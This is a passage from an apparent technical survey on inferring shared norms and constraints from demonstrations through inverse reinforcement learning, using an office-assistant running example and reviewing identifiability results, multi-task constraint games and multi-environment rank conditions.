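The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues is an extreme case, because it achieves the best possible order of shortfall without ever ruling out a candidate. When its estimate moves far enough in some direction, it drops what it has recorded about that direction. If the true weights lie within distance 1 of zero, their theorem guarantees only that the final estimate is within about 1.46 of the truth, whereas the initial guess of zero was already within 1. Sakaue also notes that a limit on the total shortfall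 still allows infinitely many suboptimal recommendations, since the learner could keep making smaller and smaller errors.

Identifying θ also requires overlap in the data. If the options for doing a job either forward a private message and skip the manager's approval, or do neither, the two behaviors always occur together. No choice of task reward will then show which one the employee minds. Amin and colleagues define a score for how widely the options vary. When the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task rewards, their limit on the error is inversely proportional to this score.

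Where a demonstration begins also matters. If the assistant goes wrong halfway through a job and the employee restarts it, she may never reach the situation that caused the trouble. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over at the point of the error. Single runs are noisier than full descriptions of behaviour, so their limit on the number of mistakes rises to roughly d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

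### When nobody knows the task rewards

These results all rely on the learner knowing R. Suppose that it has to infer the task rewards too. Pick any numbers δ(s) for the states, add them to θ, and subtract them from the reward of every task i:

(θ + δ) + (Rᵢ − δ) = θ + Rᵢ.

Behaviour depends only on the total, so both versions predict the same behaviour in every task. The employee in the table had θ = −0.3 for forwarding, and her three tasks added 0, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone with θ = 0.2 whose tasks added −0.5, 0 and −0.25 would have made the same choices. That person likes leaking messages, but two of the three tasks discourage it. An assistant that learned this version would leak a message in any new task that gave no reason for or against it.

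Adding tasks doesn't help us separate the shared reward θ from the task-specific rewards. In the best case, the data give us the exact total reward for d states in each of N tasks, which is N × d numbers. We need to find (N + 1) × d numbers, because θ has d and each task has d more. Each extra task adds d totals and d unknowns, so we are always d numbers short. Changing the dynamics can help us find the totals, but not split them into shared and task-specific parts. We can still learn how the tasks' goals differ. In both versions, forwarding is worth 0.5 more in the second task than in the first.

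### Assumptions that could break the tie

We need some fact or assumption beyond behaviour to fix δ. The table compares four such facts or assumptions in two offices. Each office has five jobs, and its staff have a θ of −0.3 for forwarding private messages. In the first office, forwarding adds 0 in three jobs, 0.25 in one and 0.5 in another. In the second, clients are always in a hurry, so forwarding adds 0.25 in three jobs and 0.5 in two. We assume that the learner knows all the totals exactly.

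| Assumption | Estimate of θ in the first office | Estimate of θ in the second office |
|---|---|---|
| People pursue the stated goals | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Task rewards average to zero | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Task rewards are sparse | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| One known job has no goal | −0.3 | No such job |

When we rely on stated goals, we assume that we can quantify each goal and that people pursue it without other aims specific to the job. Suppose that staff privately gain an extra 0.1 from finishing quickly in every job. The learner would then estimate θ as −0.2 instead of −0.3. If the private gain varied between jobs, no single θ would fit them all, and the learner could at least tell that an assumption was wrong. Stated goals also leave a lot out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which users left some requirements unsaid, such as privacy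 or situational constraints. The best model passed 48.3% of them. If we treated everything unsaid as part of θ, we would mix general standards with the details of individual jobs.

If task rewards average to zero, θ is the average of the totals. This assumes that, on average, people's tasks give them as much reason to take an action as to avoid it. The assumption is poor for leaks, because many jobs go faster if somebody leaks and few give people an extra reason to keep a secret. If we averaged the totals in the second office, we would conclude that the staff like leaking.

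The sparsity assumption is that most jobs give people no reason for or against a particular action. Choosing θ to minimize the sum of the absolute task rewards gives the median of the totals. This works in the first office, where forwarding makes no difference to three of the five jobs. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, make a similar assumption, that a person starts from a baseline reward and changes it as little as possible for each task. They tried several ways of measuring the change on simulated journeys over hilly ground. The Huber penalty, which penalizes large changes less than squaring does, was the most accurate on average. But each task in the simulation added a reward only at its destination, so the task rewards were sparse by design. They also scored the learned rewards as a whole, without checking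 whether the baseline was right.

A job with no goal would show θ directly if people with nothing to do had no purposes of their own and the norm still applied to them. But idle staff may want to look busy, and they may not handle any private messages. Even if they do, an employee who never forwards one shows only that her θ is negative, not how strongly she objects.

### Learning many tasks together

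Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on stated goals in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They gave simulated robot arms known task rewards, such as closing a drawer, plus a hidden "common-sense" reward for moving at a certain speed. When they inferred the hidden reward from a single task, the arm trained alongside it moved correctly, but the inferred reward correlated only 0.18 with the true one. A new arm trained on the inferred reward did not learn the right speed, even for the same task.

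Glazer and colleagues then varied the data in two ways. With five different targets for one task, new arms reached 82–93% of the intended speed on new targets but only 20–50% on other tasks. With six tasks and five targets for each, the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one on an unseen task. Arms trained on it moved at 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for arms that had only the task reward. So changing the details of one task was a poor substitute for changing the task. A rival method that inferred each task's whole reward reached a speed of only 0.11, although it had demonstrations from the test task. The shared reward was much simpler than most norms, however, and it applied in exactly the same way to every task. (Related methods infer prohibitions common to all the tasks, which cannot express a mild dislike of, say, wasting electricity.)

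Meta-learning methods use many tasks to learn a new one quickly. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) divides meta-learning methods for inverse reinforcement learning into two groups. Context-based methods learn a short code for each task and a reward function that takes the code as an input. Nothing prevents the code from containing part of the norm. Gradient-based methods learn a starting reward that a small adjustment can turn into the reward for any of the tasks.

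We could treat such a starting reward as θ, but that would bring back the assumptions in the table. If we expect the tasks' rewards to follow a bell curve around θ, the best estimate of θ is the average of the totals. If we expect most of the rewards to equal θ and a few to be far from it, the best estimate is close to the median. Such a prior can make up for having few demonstrations per task, but we would be choosing between values of δ without evidence.

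Liu and Zhang train a classifier to judge whether an action belongs to the task in a given demonstration. The classifier and a signal that guides the robot back towards expert behaviour together raised average success to 81.2%, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task. But the negative examples include actions from other tasks, so anything experts do in every task appears as both a positive and a negative example. The classifier therefore learns little about norms from comparing tasks in this way. It may learn more from the robot's own failed attempts, which are also negative examples.

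*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "task" as anyone or anything with its own reward, so two commuters count as two tasks. The method assumes that everyone's behaviour combines the same few patterns in different proportions, so data from one task can fill gaps in another. For this to work, the tasks that visit a state must, between them, vary along every pattern. When Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the tasks most informative about one pattern, errors along that pattern grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations from other tasks. In a simulated recommendation system with 128 tasks, their reward estimates for states that a task had never visited correlated at 0.78 with the true rewards, compared with 0.18 when they fitted each task separately.

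They also assume that the average reward over the actions in each state is known. This fixes each task's total reward but does not divide it into θ and R. Applying the assumption of a few patterns to the task goals could make the division less ambiguous. Suppose that goals in an office differ only in how much they reward speed and low cost. Then δ can move only speed and cost between θ and the goals, and a penalty for publishing home addresses has to stay in θ. This would fail if part of the reward were the same in every goal, because that part would look like it belonged to θ.

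### Language-model agents and hidden norms

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn a norm while doing their own tasks. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café. There are 6 to 10 agents in all, and they run different errands under one hidden rule, such as which door to use. The 50 rules are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on norms it already knows. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the rule.

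The best model Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials, and in 51.3% when the layout was also new. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of trials, but in 90.7% when they told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply.

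The shift ambiguity may explain some of this. The newcomer doesn't know where the others are going, so a detour could be due to a rule or a destination. But the ambiguity can't explain the case in which GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty before the model gave it up, and it did so only after receiving a penalty itself. Those 173 moves were evidence against the rule whatever the agents' goals were.

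Penalties can also distinguish a norm from a habit common to every task. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, with no penalty for anyone who lacked it. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules. Every violation in these simulations brings an immediate, visible penalty, whereas in an office a colleague may object days later, in private, or not at all.

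## Norms as prohibitions: learning from tempting options that people refuse

In an office where hardly anyone leaks, an assistant may rarely see a colleague object to a leak, but it can observe which options people pass up. If forwarding a private message would finish a job sooner and an employee writes a summary instead, something besides the job must be stopping her from forwarding it. Inverse constraint learning infers prohibitions from such refusals.

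The model adds a cost function c to the Markov decision process. The demonstrator earns as much task reward r as she can while keeping her expected total cost within a limit δ:

maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ.

Here J(π, r) and J(π, c) are the expected totals of r and c under the policy π. For an absolute ban on leaks, c is 1 for a leak and 0 for everything else, and the limit is 0. The learner knows r and has to find c. Knowing r also avoids the shift ambiguity between norms and task goals, as long as people really pursue the stated reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many methods for finding c.

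### Why one task produces too many bans

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an early method that chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose an employee can answer a supplier by forwarding a message (worth 5), writing a summary (worth 4) or phoning (worth 3). She chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and she writes a summary ten times out of ten.

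| Rule | Chance of a summary each time | Chance of ten summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is forbidden | 24% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| No forwarding | 73% | 4% |
| No forwarding and no phoning | 100% | 100% |

The last rule fits best, even though nobody in the office minds phoning. Banning an option she never used always improves the fit, because it shifts probability to the options she did use, so the best explanation of a single task forbids everything she didn't do.

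Requiring each ban to improve the fit by some minimum amount does not fully prevent false bans. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, used such a threshold on a small grid with impassable water. Their data mixed ten paths from a traveller who liked grass with ten from one who liked rocks, without labelling which traveller took each path. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited.

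### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the search as a game between two programs. The policy player finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint that makes the policies found so far look as costly as possible compared with the demonstrator's. They take turns, which amounts to solving

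max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and λ is a price on violations that rises as long as the policy player exceeds the limit.

In the office, nothing is forbidden in the first round, so the policy player forwards the message. The employee never does this, so the constraint player penalizes forwarding. In the second round, the policy player writes a summary, as she does, and the constraint player has nothing left to penalize. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found along the way gives a policy that earns as much reward as the employee's. That policy's violations of the true constraint exceed hers by an amount that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. This holds even if she is not very good at the job.

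The result applies only to the task in the data. Many training methods also make the policy player occasionally try every action. The constraint player then gains by penalizing every situation the employee never entered, which again bans phoning.

Kim and colleagues therefore extend the game to several tasks in one environment. Each task has its own known reward and policy player, but they all share one constraint. The constraint player may choose only constraints that every demonstrator satisfied, and its score is the total over all the tasks. If a demonstrator phones a client in another task, the constraint player can no longer forbid phoning.

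### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues first give a condition for identifying the constraint exactly. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each action in each state. The constraint limits a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies that exactly reach the limit lie on a flat surface (a hyperplane), with permitted policies on one side and forbidden ones on the other. Determining a hyperplane takes as many independent points as there are dimensions. The condition therefore requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others. The constraint must also keep each expert from getting a higher reward. A 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves would need 400 such policies.

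For a small example, suppose the staff write, check their work and attend meetings, and a norm requires at least as much checking as writing. In one rushed job, an employee spends 40% of her time writing, 40% checking and 20% in meetings. In another, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If we know that the limit is zero, the costs of the three activities must satisfy

0.4w + 0.4k + 0.2m = 0 and 0.3w + 0.3k + 0.4m = 0.

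Apart from rescaling, the only solution is w = 1, k = −1 and m = 0, which is the norm. Two jobs are enough for three activities because the shares add up to 1. In a relaxed job, she might write for 20% of the time and check for 50%. That would show only that this much checking is allowed, not where the limit lies.

The condition suits limits of this kind better than absolute bans, because it excludes policies at the edge of what is possible. Someone who never leaks is at that edge, since they can't leak any less.

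The second result requires less. It assumes that the tasks in the data and all future tasks are random draws from the same distribution. Given enough tasks, a policy trained under the learned constraint will, on average over new tasks, get almost as much reward as the experts and violate the true constraint only slightly more. The number of tasks needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. It grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints.

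An average can hide rare violations, though. If one job in a thousand tempts people to publish clients' home addresses, an assistant could publish them on every such job and add only 0.001 violations per job to the average. The guarantee also no longer holds if the office takes on a new kind of work.

### Ten tasks in a maze

Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task game with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but the experts received a penalty for every step they spent doing so. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal. The learner knew the goals and had to infer the walls from the experts' routes, without trying the real maze.

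A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues then trained ten networks, one for each task, and combined them by taking either the average or the maximum of their outputs. Neither produced a reasonable map. We should expect this if each network marks as forbidden whatever its own expert did not do. For a corridor that only one expert used, nine networks would output 1 (forbidden) and one would output 0, so the average would be 0.9 and the maximum 1.

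Training one network on the pooled data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. The robot matched the experts' reward and violations across the tasks after a single round, well before the map was accurate. So success on the demonstrated tasks is weak evidence that a learner has found the right constraint.

Strong assumptions about the form of the constraint can partly replace varied tasks. In another test, Kim and colleagues specified in advance that the constraint was a speed limit, and the learner estimated the limit of 0.75 from a single task with an error of 0.006.

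### Refusals are informative only when people are tempted

Pooling tasks removes false bans, but finding a real ban requires tasks in which breaking it would earn more reward. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much more reward the demonstrator would have earned by taking a different action once and then carrying on as usual. If an action would have earned more but she never takes it, it must violate the constraint, because otherwise she would have taken it. If it would have earned the same or less, the constraint isn't needed to explain why she avoids it. Yue and colleagues call such actions "non-critical" and, by convention, leave them out of the constraint to keep it small, so their omission is not evidence that they are allowed.

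We can see the difference in two office tasks. When an employee answers a supplier, forwarding a confidential message is worth 5 and writing a summary is worth 3. When she books a venue, forwarding the message is worth only 1 because it is irrelevant to the booking, and a plain reply is worth 5. Suppose she chooses noisily between the two options in each task, and we initially assign a 50% probability to a ban on forwarding.

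| Job | Chance that she refuses to forward without a ban | Probability of a ban after one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the supplier | 12% | 89% |
| Booking the venue | 98% | 50.5% |

About 117 venue bookings would provide as much evidence as one refusal with the supplier. If she always chose the best option, no number of bookings would provide any. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of jobs in which everybody obeys a norm and still provide almost no evidence of it, if breaking the norm would have brought no advantage in those jobs.

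When we can assign jobs, we can choose ones that tempt people to break a norm. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does something similar for robots by repeatedly choosing start and goal points whose demonstrations should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In an office, we could assign a job that an employee could finish much faster by leaking client data, and use invented data so that nobody is harmed if the employee gives in.

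Computers can also search existing records for temptations. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the local dynamics from safe demonstrations, then generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and use it as synthetic evidence of what the demonstrators refused. In simulated robot tasks, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods for learning from a fixed dataset, although some of those methods had data from policies that might break the rules. But the search can find only temptations that the tasks contain, and an error in the learned dynamics could make an impossible shortcut look like a refused one.

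### Recovering the constraint or only behaving safely

Researchers disagree about whether a learner needs to identify the constraint. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, try to recover the forbidden region itself. They reason that if a demonstrator takes the most efficient safe path, every more efficient path must enter the forbidden region. On a grid of 25 squares, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden regions. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

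| Demonstrations | Using only the squares people visited | Also using cheaper paths they refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstrations could distinguish the last three candidates. They differ only in two squares, and no task has a higher-reward path that enters just one of those two and otherwise stays on safe squares.

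Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be sure only about the part of a forbidden region that lies within one step of its edge. Any path farther in must first cross this outer layer, so people would avoid the interior even if only the outer layer were forbidden. Similarly, if staff may not open a client's private folder, their behaviour can't show whether copying files from it would be a separate offence. If the task is to take the shortest path, a demonstrator who walks in a straight line reveals no prohibitions, because there was no shorter path to refuse.

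A later paper, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), assumes that the forbidden region has a known kind of shape, such as a box, so the learner can draw conclusions about places that no path has crossed. Chou, Ozay and Berenson sort situations into guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe and unsure, and note that demonstrations may never reach some parts of a constraint.

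Kim and colleagues call identifiability "too strong a goal" because it requires knowing the cost of every action in every state. A learner that has no reason to enter some states can behave safely without knowing what is forbidden there. This argument is good for a robot whose future tasks resemble its past ones, but weaker for norms, because we want the assistant to keep confidences in jobs that bring new temptations. For that purpose, a learner that reports where it is unsure is more useful than one that guesses. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that work on learning constraints had not focused on identifiability, and Zhang and colleagues still find few guarantees of accuracy for methods based on reinforcement learning.

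### When the learner does not know what people wanted

All of these methods can mistake a preference for a prohibition. If the employee enjoys writing summaries, a learner that counts only the time summaries take will infer that she is forbidden to forward messages. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this by not using the rewards. They assume that every demonstrator stays within the same limits and that each limit caps a weighted sum of measurable features. Any mixture of policies within the limits is then also within them, so the learner may use any mixture of the demonstrated policies, but nothing else.

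Suppose one employee sends 2 unchecked emails a day and works 6 hours of overtime a week, and another sends 6 and works 2. An assistant that models itself on them is allowed to send 4 and work 4, which is an even mixture of their behavior, but not to send 5 and work 5. It is also not allowed to send 1 and work 1, although this looks harmless, because the data do not rule out a norm that requires a minimum of overtime. Lindner and colleagues prove that we can't guarantee the safety of any policy outside the mixtures, because some rewards and constraints would make the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

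They also show why adding a fixed penalty to every task's reward may fail. Suppose staff may skip review for at most half of their messages. Skipping review is worth 1 per message in a quiet job and 3 in a rushed one, so they skip it for exactly half in both. A penalty would leave them willing to stop at half only if it equalled the gain, which is 1 in the quiet job and 3 in the rushed one. No single penalty fits both, even when the learner knows the task rewards. This is a problem for modelling norms as a fixed reward θ. Kim and colleagues avoid it by scaling the penalty separately for each task.

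In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then asked the learner to drive straight on. It stayed safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to do well. When the set of permitted mixtures was small, the learner occasionally found no acceptable way to drive and stood still before the junction. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to replaying past behaviour can do very badly on a new task. The driving result shows that a learner using mixtures can sometimes do more than replay past behaviour, but it still does not distinguish an action that nobody wanted to take from one that everybody refused.

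### Taking a constraint to a new environment

Writing a norm as a constraint has an advantage when the rewards change. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a constraint with learning a correction to the reward, such as −10 for a leak. A large enough new reward can outweigh the correction, but a transferred constraint still keeps the learner safe wherever the violations that tempted people in the old environment are also possible in the new one. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed is higher for the constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

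Changes in the dynamics are harder to handle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover both the forbidden states and every state from which a violation has become inevitable. A careful demonstrator avoids both, so her behaviour cannot separate them. If the office's mail system sends every draft after a minute and has no cancel button, nobody will paste private figures into a draft, and the assistant will conclude that pasting them is forbidden. In an office where people can delete their drafts, that ban would be needlessly strict.

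Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations each, the learner inferred a larger forbidden area for the car that turned and changed speed less easily. If the more agile car used that car's constraint, it would avoid places it could safely enter. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids.

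## Varying the environment: when two worlds are enough to recover a reward

Demonstrations under several dynamics can show what a person finds rewarding as well as what is forbidden. Suppose an employee usually locks the filing cabinet when she finds it open, and usually leaves it alone when it is locked. Perhaps she wants the cabinet to be locked, or she likes the act of locking it. If the lock works, both motives can produce the same behaviour. If the lock is broken and turning the key does nothing, only someone who likes the act will keep turning it.

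### One environment leaves one free number for each state

The cabinet has two states, locked and open. The employee has two actions, leaving the key alone ("stay") and turning it ("switch"). Her discount factor is 0.9, and her choices are noisy in the standard way. The table gives a reward function for each motive.

| What she does | She wants it locked | She likes locking it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it locked | 1 | 0 |
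| Turns the key to unlock it | 1 | −9 |
| Leaves it open | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the key to lock it | 0 | 9 |

In the first column, she earns 1 for every step that starts with the cabinet locked. Both columns predict that she turns the key 71% of the time when the cabinet is open and leaves it alone 71% of the time when it is locked.

Cao and colleagues' formula describes this ambiguity. One noisy policy leaves one free number v(s) for each state, so here there are two. Raising both by the same amount adds a harmless constant to every reward, but changing one relative to the other moves us between the columns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to continuous ones, such as the position of a robot arm.

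### The rank condition

Now suppose that a second demonstrator has the same reward but acts in another environment. The formula holds in both environments, and the two expressions for the reward must agree for every state s and action a:

λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s).

We know the policies, the dynamics, the discount factors and the amount of noise λ. The only unknowns are v₁ and v₂, which contain 2|S| numbers, where |S| is the number of states. Cao and colleagues proved that such a pair of environments is enough if the equations leave nothing open but a constant, though they gave no easy way to check this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Write Tₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a,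 and I for the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

[ I − γ₁T₁,ₐ   I − γ₂T₂,ₐ ]

and stack the blocks on top of one another. (The second half has a minus sign in the equations, but this doesn't affect the rank.) The rank of the stacked matrix is the number of independent equations we have.

Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the highest rank possible. The rank can't reach 2|S| because adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) in every state without changing anyone's behaviour. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the equations determine the reward except for this constant. If the rank is lower, some other change to v₁ and v₂ also satisfies every equation, and it alters the reward by more than a constant.

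Most pairs of environments with unrelated dynamics pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the maximum, every time.

### The cabinet with a faulty lock

The second environment is a cabinet with a faulty lock, so each of the two actions has the other's effect with probability p. Both environments use the discount factor γ.

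We can split any change to the two states' values into a part that moves them together, (1, 1), and a part that moves them in opposite directions, (1, −1). In the (1, 1) direction, every entry of the matrix becomes 1 − γ, so we get only one independent equation. In the (1, −1) direction, a working "stay" multiplies the values by 1 and a working "switch" by −1. The faulty versions multiply them by 1 − 2p and −(1 − 2p). The matrix becomes

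| | Working lock | Faulty lock |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 − γ | 1 − γ(1 − 2p) |
| Switch | 1 + γ | 1 + γ(1 − 2p) |

and its determinant is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ(1 − 2p)) − (1 + γ)(1 − γ(1 − 2p)) = −4γp.

For any p above zero, the determinant is nonzero, so this direction supplies two independent equations. With the first equation, that makes three, or 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is identifiable even if the lock malfunctions only once in a million turns.

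A small p isn't very useful in practice. The next table shows how often the employee should turn the key when she finds the faulty cabinet open.

| Chance p of the opposite effect | She wants it locked | She likes locking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.99% |

We would need about 14 observations at an open cabinet for the gap between the two predictions to reach two standard errors when p is 0.1, and about 650 when p is 0.01. A smaller p also makes the recovered reward more sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose p is 0.01, the employee actually wants the cabinet locked, and we estimate that she turns the key 72% of the time when the true figure is 70.7%. Solving the equations then gives a reward of 3.1 for the act of locking, even though she does not value the act itself. With p at 0.5, an error of the same size gives a reward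 of only 0.05.

Errors in the dynamics matter in the same way. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to these errors, and give a test for estimated dynamics that allows for a known margin of error. For p = 0.01, the cabinet passes this test only if we know each lock's chance of misbehaving to within about 0.4 percentage points. With much larger errors, we couldn't be sure that the two locks differed.

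### Measuring how different two environments are

The rank test is pass/fail, so it cannot distinguish a useful pair of environments from a nearly useless one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the demonstrators prefer state 1 to state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever they do. In the other, it is 0 with probability 25%, except that one action in state 0 slightly raises that probability. The pair passes the rank test, but the demonstrators have so little influence over the next state that they would behave almost identically if they preferred state 0. A learner could therefore get the reward backwards and still explain both datasets nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where anyone in state 1 can choose whether to leave,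 the learner would leave more often than not, while the demonstrators would usually stay.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose using angles to compare two environments. In each environment, the reward changes that do not affect behaviour form a subspace with one dimension per state. The principal angles between the two subspaces measure how far one tilts away from the other. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour in either environment. The second is the smallest angle left after removing that shared direction, and it is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

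For the cabinet with a working lock, the change that does not affect behaviour alters the rewards for "stay" and "switch" in the ratio 0.1 to 1.9. When p is 0.5, the ratio is 1 to 1. Drawn as arrows, the two ratios are 42° apart. The angle falls to 6° when p is 0.1 and to 0.6° when p is 0.01.

If a learned reward explains both demonstrators to within a small error, its error in any new environment is at most that error times a constant times 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle. This last factor is about 8 at 42°, 340 at 6° and 40,000 at 0.6°. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the idea on a windy grid, with one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned rewards then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions relabelled.

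The guarantee is too weak for planning a dataset. Under the standard noise model, the constant includes a factor that grows exponentially as people become more far-sighted or less noisy. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a noise level of 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case and that the true requirement may be much milder. The angle still helps compare possible pairs of environments.

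A small angle can help when the data come from only one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned there works nearly as well in a new environment if the largest angle between the two is small. For example, an assistant that has learned from a working lock and wrongly thinks the employee enjoys locking things will still predict her behaviour well at a lock that fails once in a hundred turns.

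### Two discount factors, or a deadline

The dynamics can stay the same if people differ in how much they care about the future. For the working lock and two discount factors, the determinant in the (1, −1) direction is 2(γ₂ − γ₁), so any difference in patience is enough. With a discount factor of 0.5, a colleague who wants the cabinet locked turns the key 62% of the time, because most of the benefit comes later, while one who likes the act of locking turns it 99% of the time, because the reward is immediate. For larger problems, Rolland and colleagues prove that two discount factors are enough if and only if the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. To check this, we subtract each other action's transition table from the first action's, stack the differences, and test whether the resulting matrix has rank |S| − 1.

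Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large.

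An office would probably struggle to get such data, because nobody records people's discount factors. A colleague who likes the act of locking and has a discount factor of 0.944 would also turn the key 62% of the time. If we don't know how patient the colleague is, we can't tell which motive the colleague has.

A deadline may be more practical than a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough when the reward stays the same over time and the job ends at a known point, because people's choices change as the end approaches. On the last step before the cabinet goes to the scrapyard, someone who wants it locked has no reason to turn the key, but someone who likes the act of locking still does. For a cabinet with a working lock, the last two steps are enough. But we have to know how much the demonstrator cares about what happens after the end. If the office is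 only closing for the night, a demonstrator who fears burglars would also lock the cabinet on the last step.

### Things that nobody's actions affect

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes an exogenous variable. The next value of such a variable depends only on its present value, not on the person's actions or the rest of the state. The variable may influence other things, and it may follow a different pattern in each environment.

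Weather is the obvious example. Suppose we lower all of the employee's rewards by 3 on rainy days. She can't make it rain less, so she has no reason to act differently. The same is true in a drier town. To see why in terms of the formula, choose values v(e) that depend only on the weather e. The reward changes by

v(e) − γ Σ P(e′|e) v(e′),

where P gives the chance of tomorrow's weather e′ given today's. Because γ is less than 1, we can always find a v that makes this expression equal to −3 for rain and 0 for dry weather, whatever the local climate. Another thousand towns would not rule this change out.

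In ordinary life, the date, public holidays and the time of day are exogenous in this sense. Exchange rates are nearly exogenous for a clerk but not for a central banker. A client's mood is not exogenous, because it depends on how the staff treat the client. Congestion on a particular road is nearly exogenous for one driver, but the congestion around the driver is not, because the driver can choose another road. Littering by strangers in a large city is also nearly exogenous for each resident. One resident's behaviour hardly changes it, so we can learn little from that behaviour about how much the resident minds a dirty city. If people slightly influence a variable, the rank test may succeed, but we should expect the same fragility as with a lock that rarely fails.

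This ambiguity is less serious for norms than it sounds, because we can still compare actions under the same conditions, such as leaking and not leaking on the day of an audit. We can't learn how much better or worse audit days are than other days, but this does no harm until somebody gains control over the variable. If the office lets its assistant schedule the audits, the assistant needs to know how the staff feel about them, and it can't learn that from records made before the change.

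### What we gain by assuming known features

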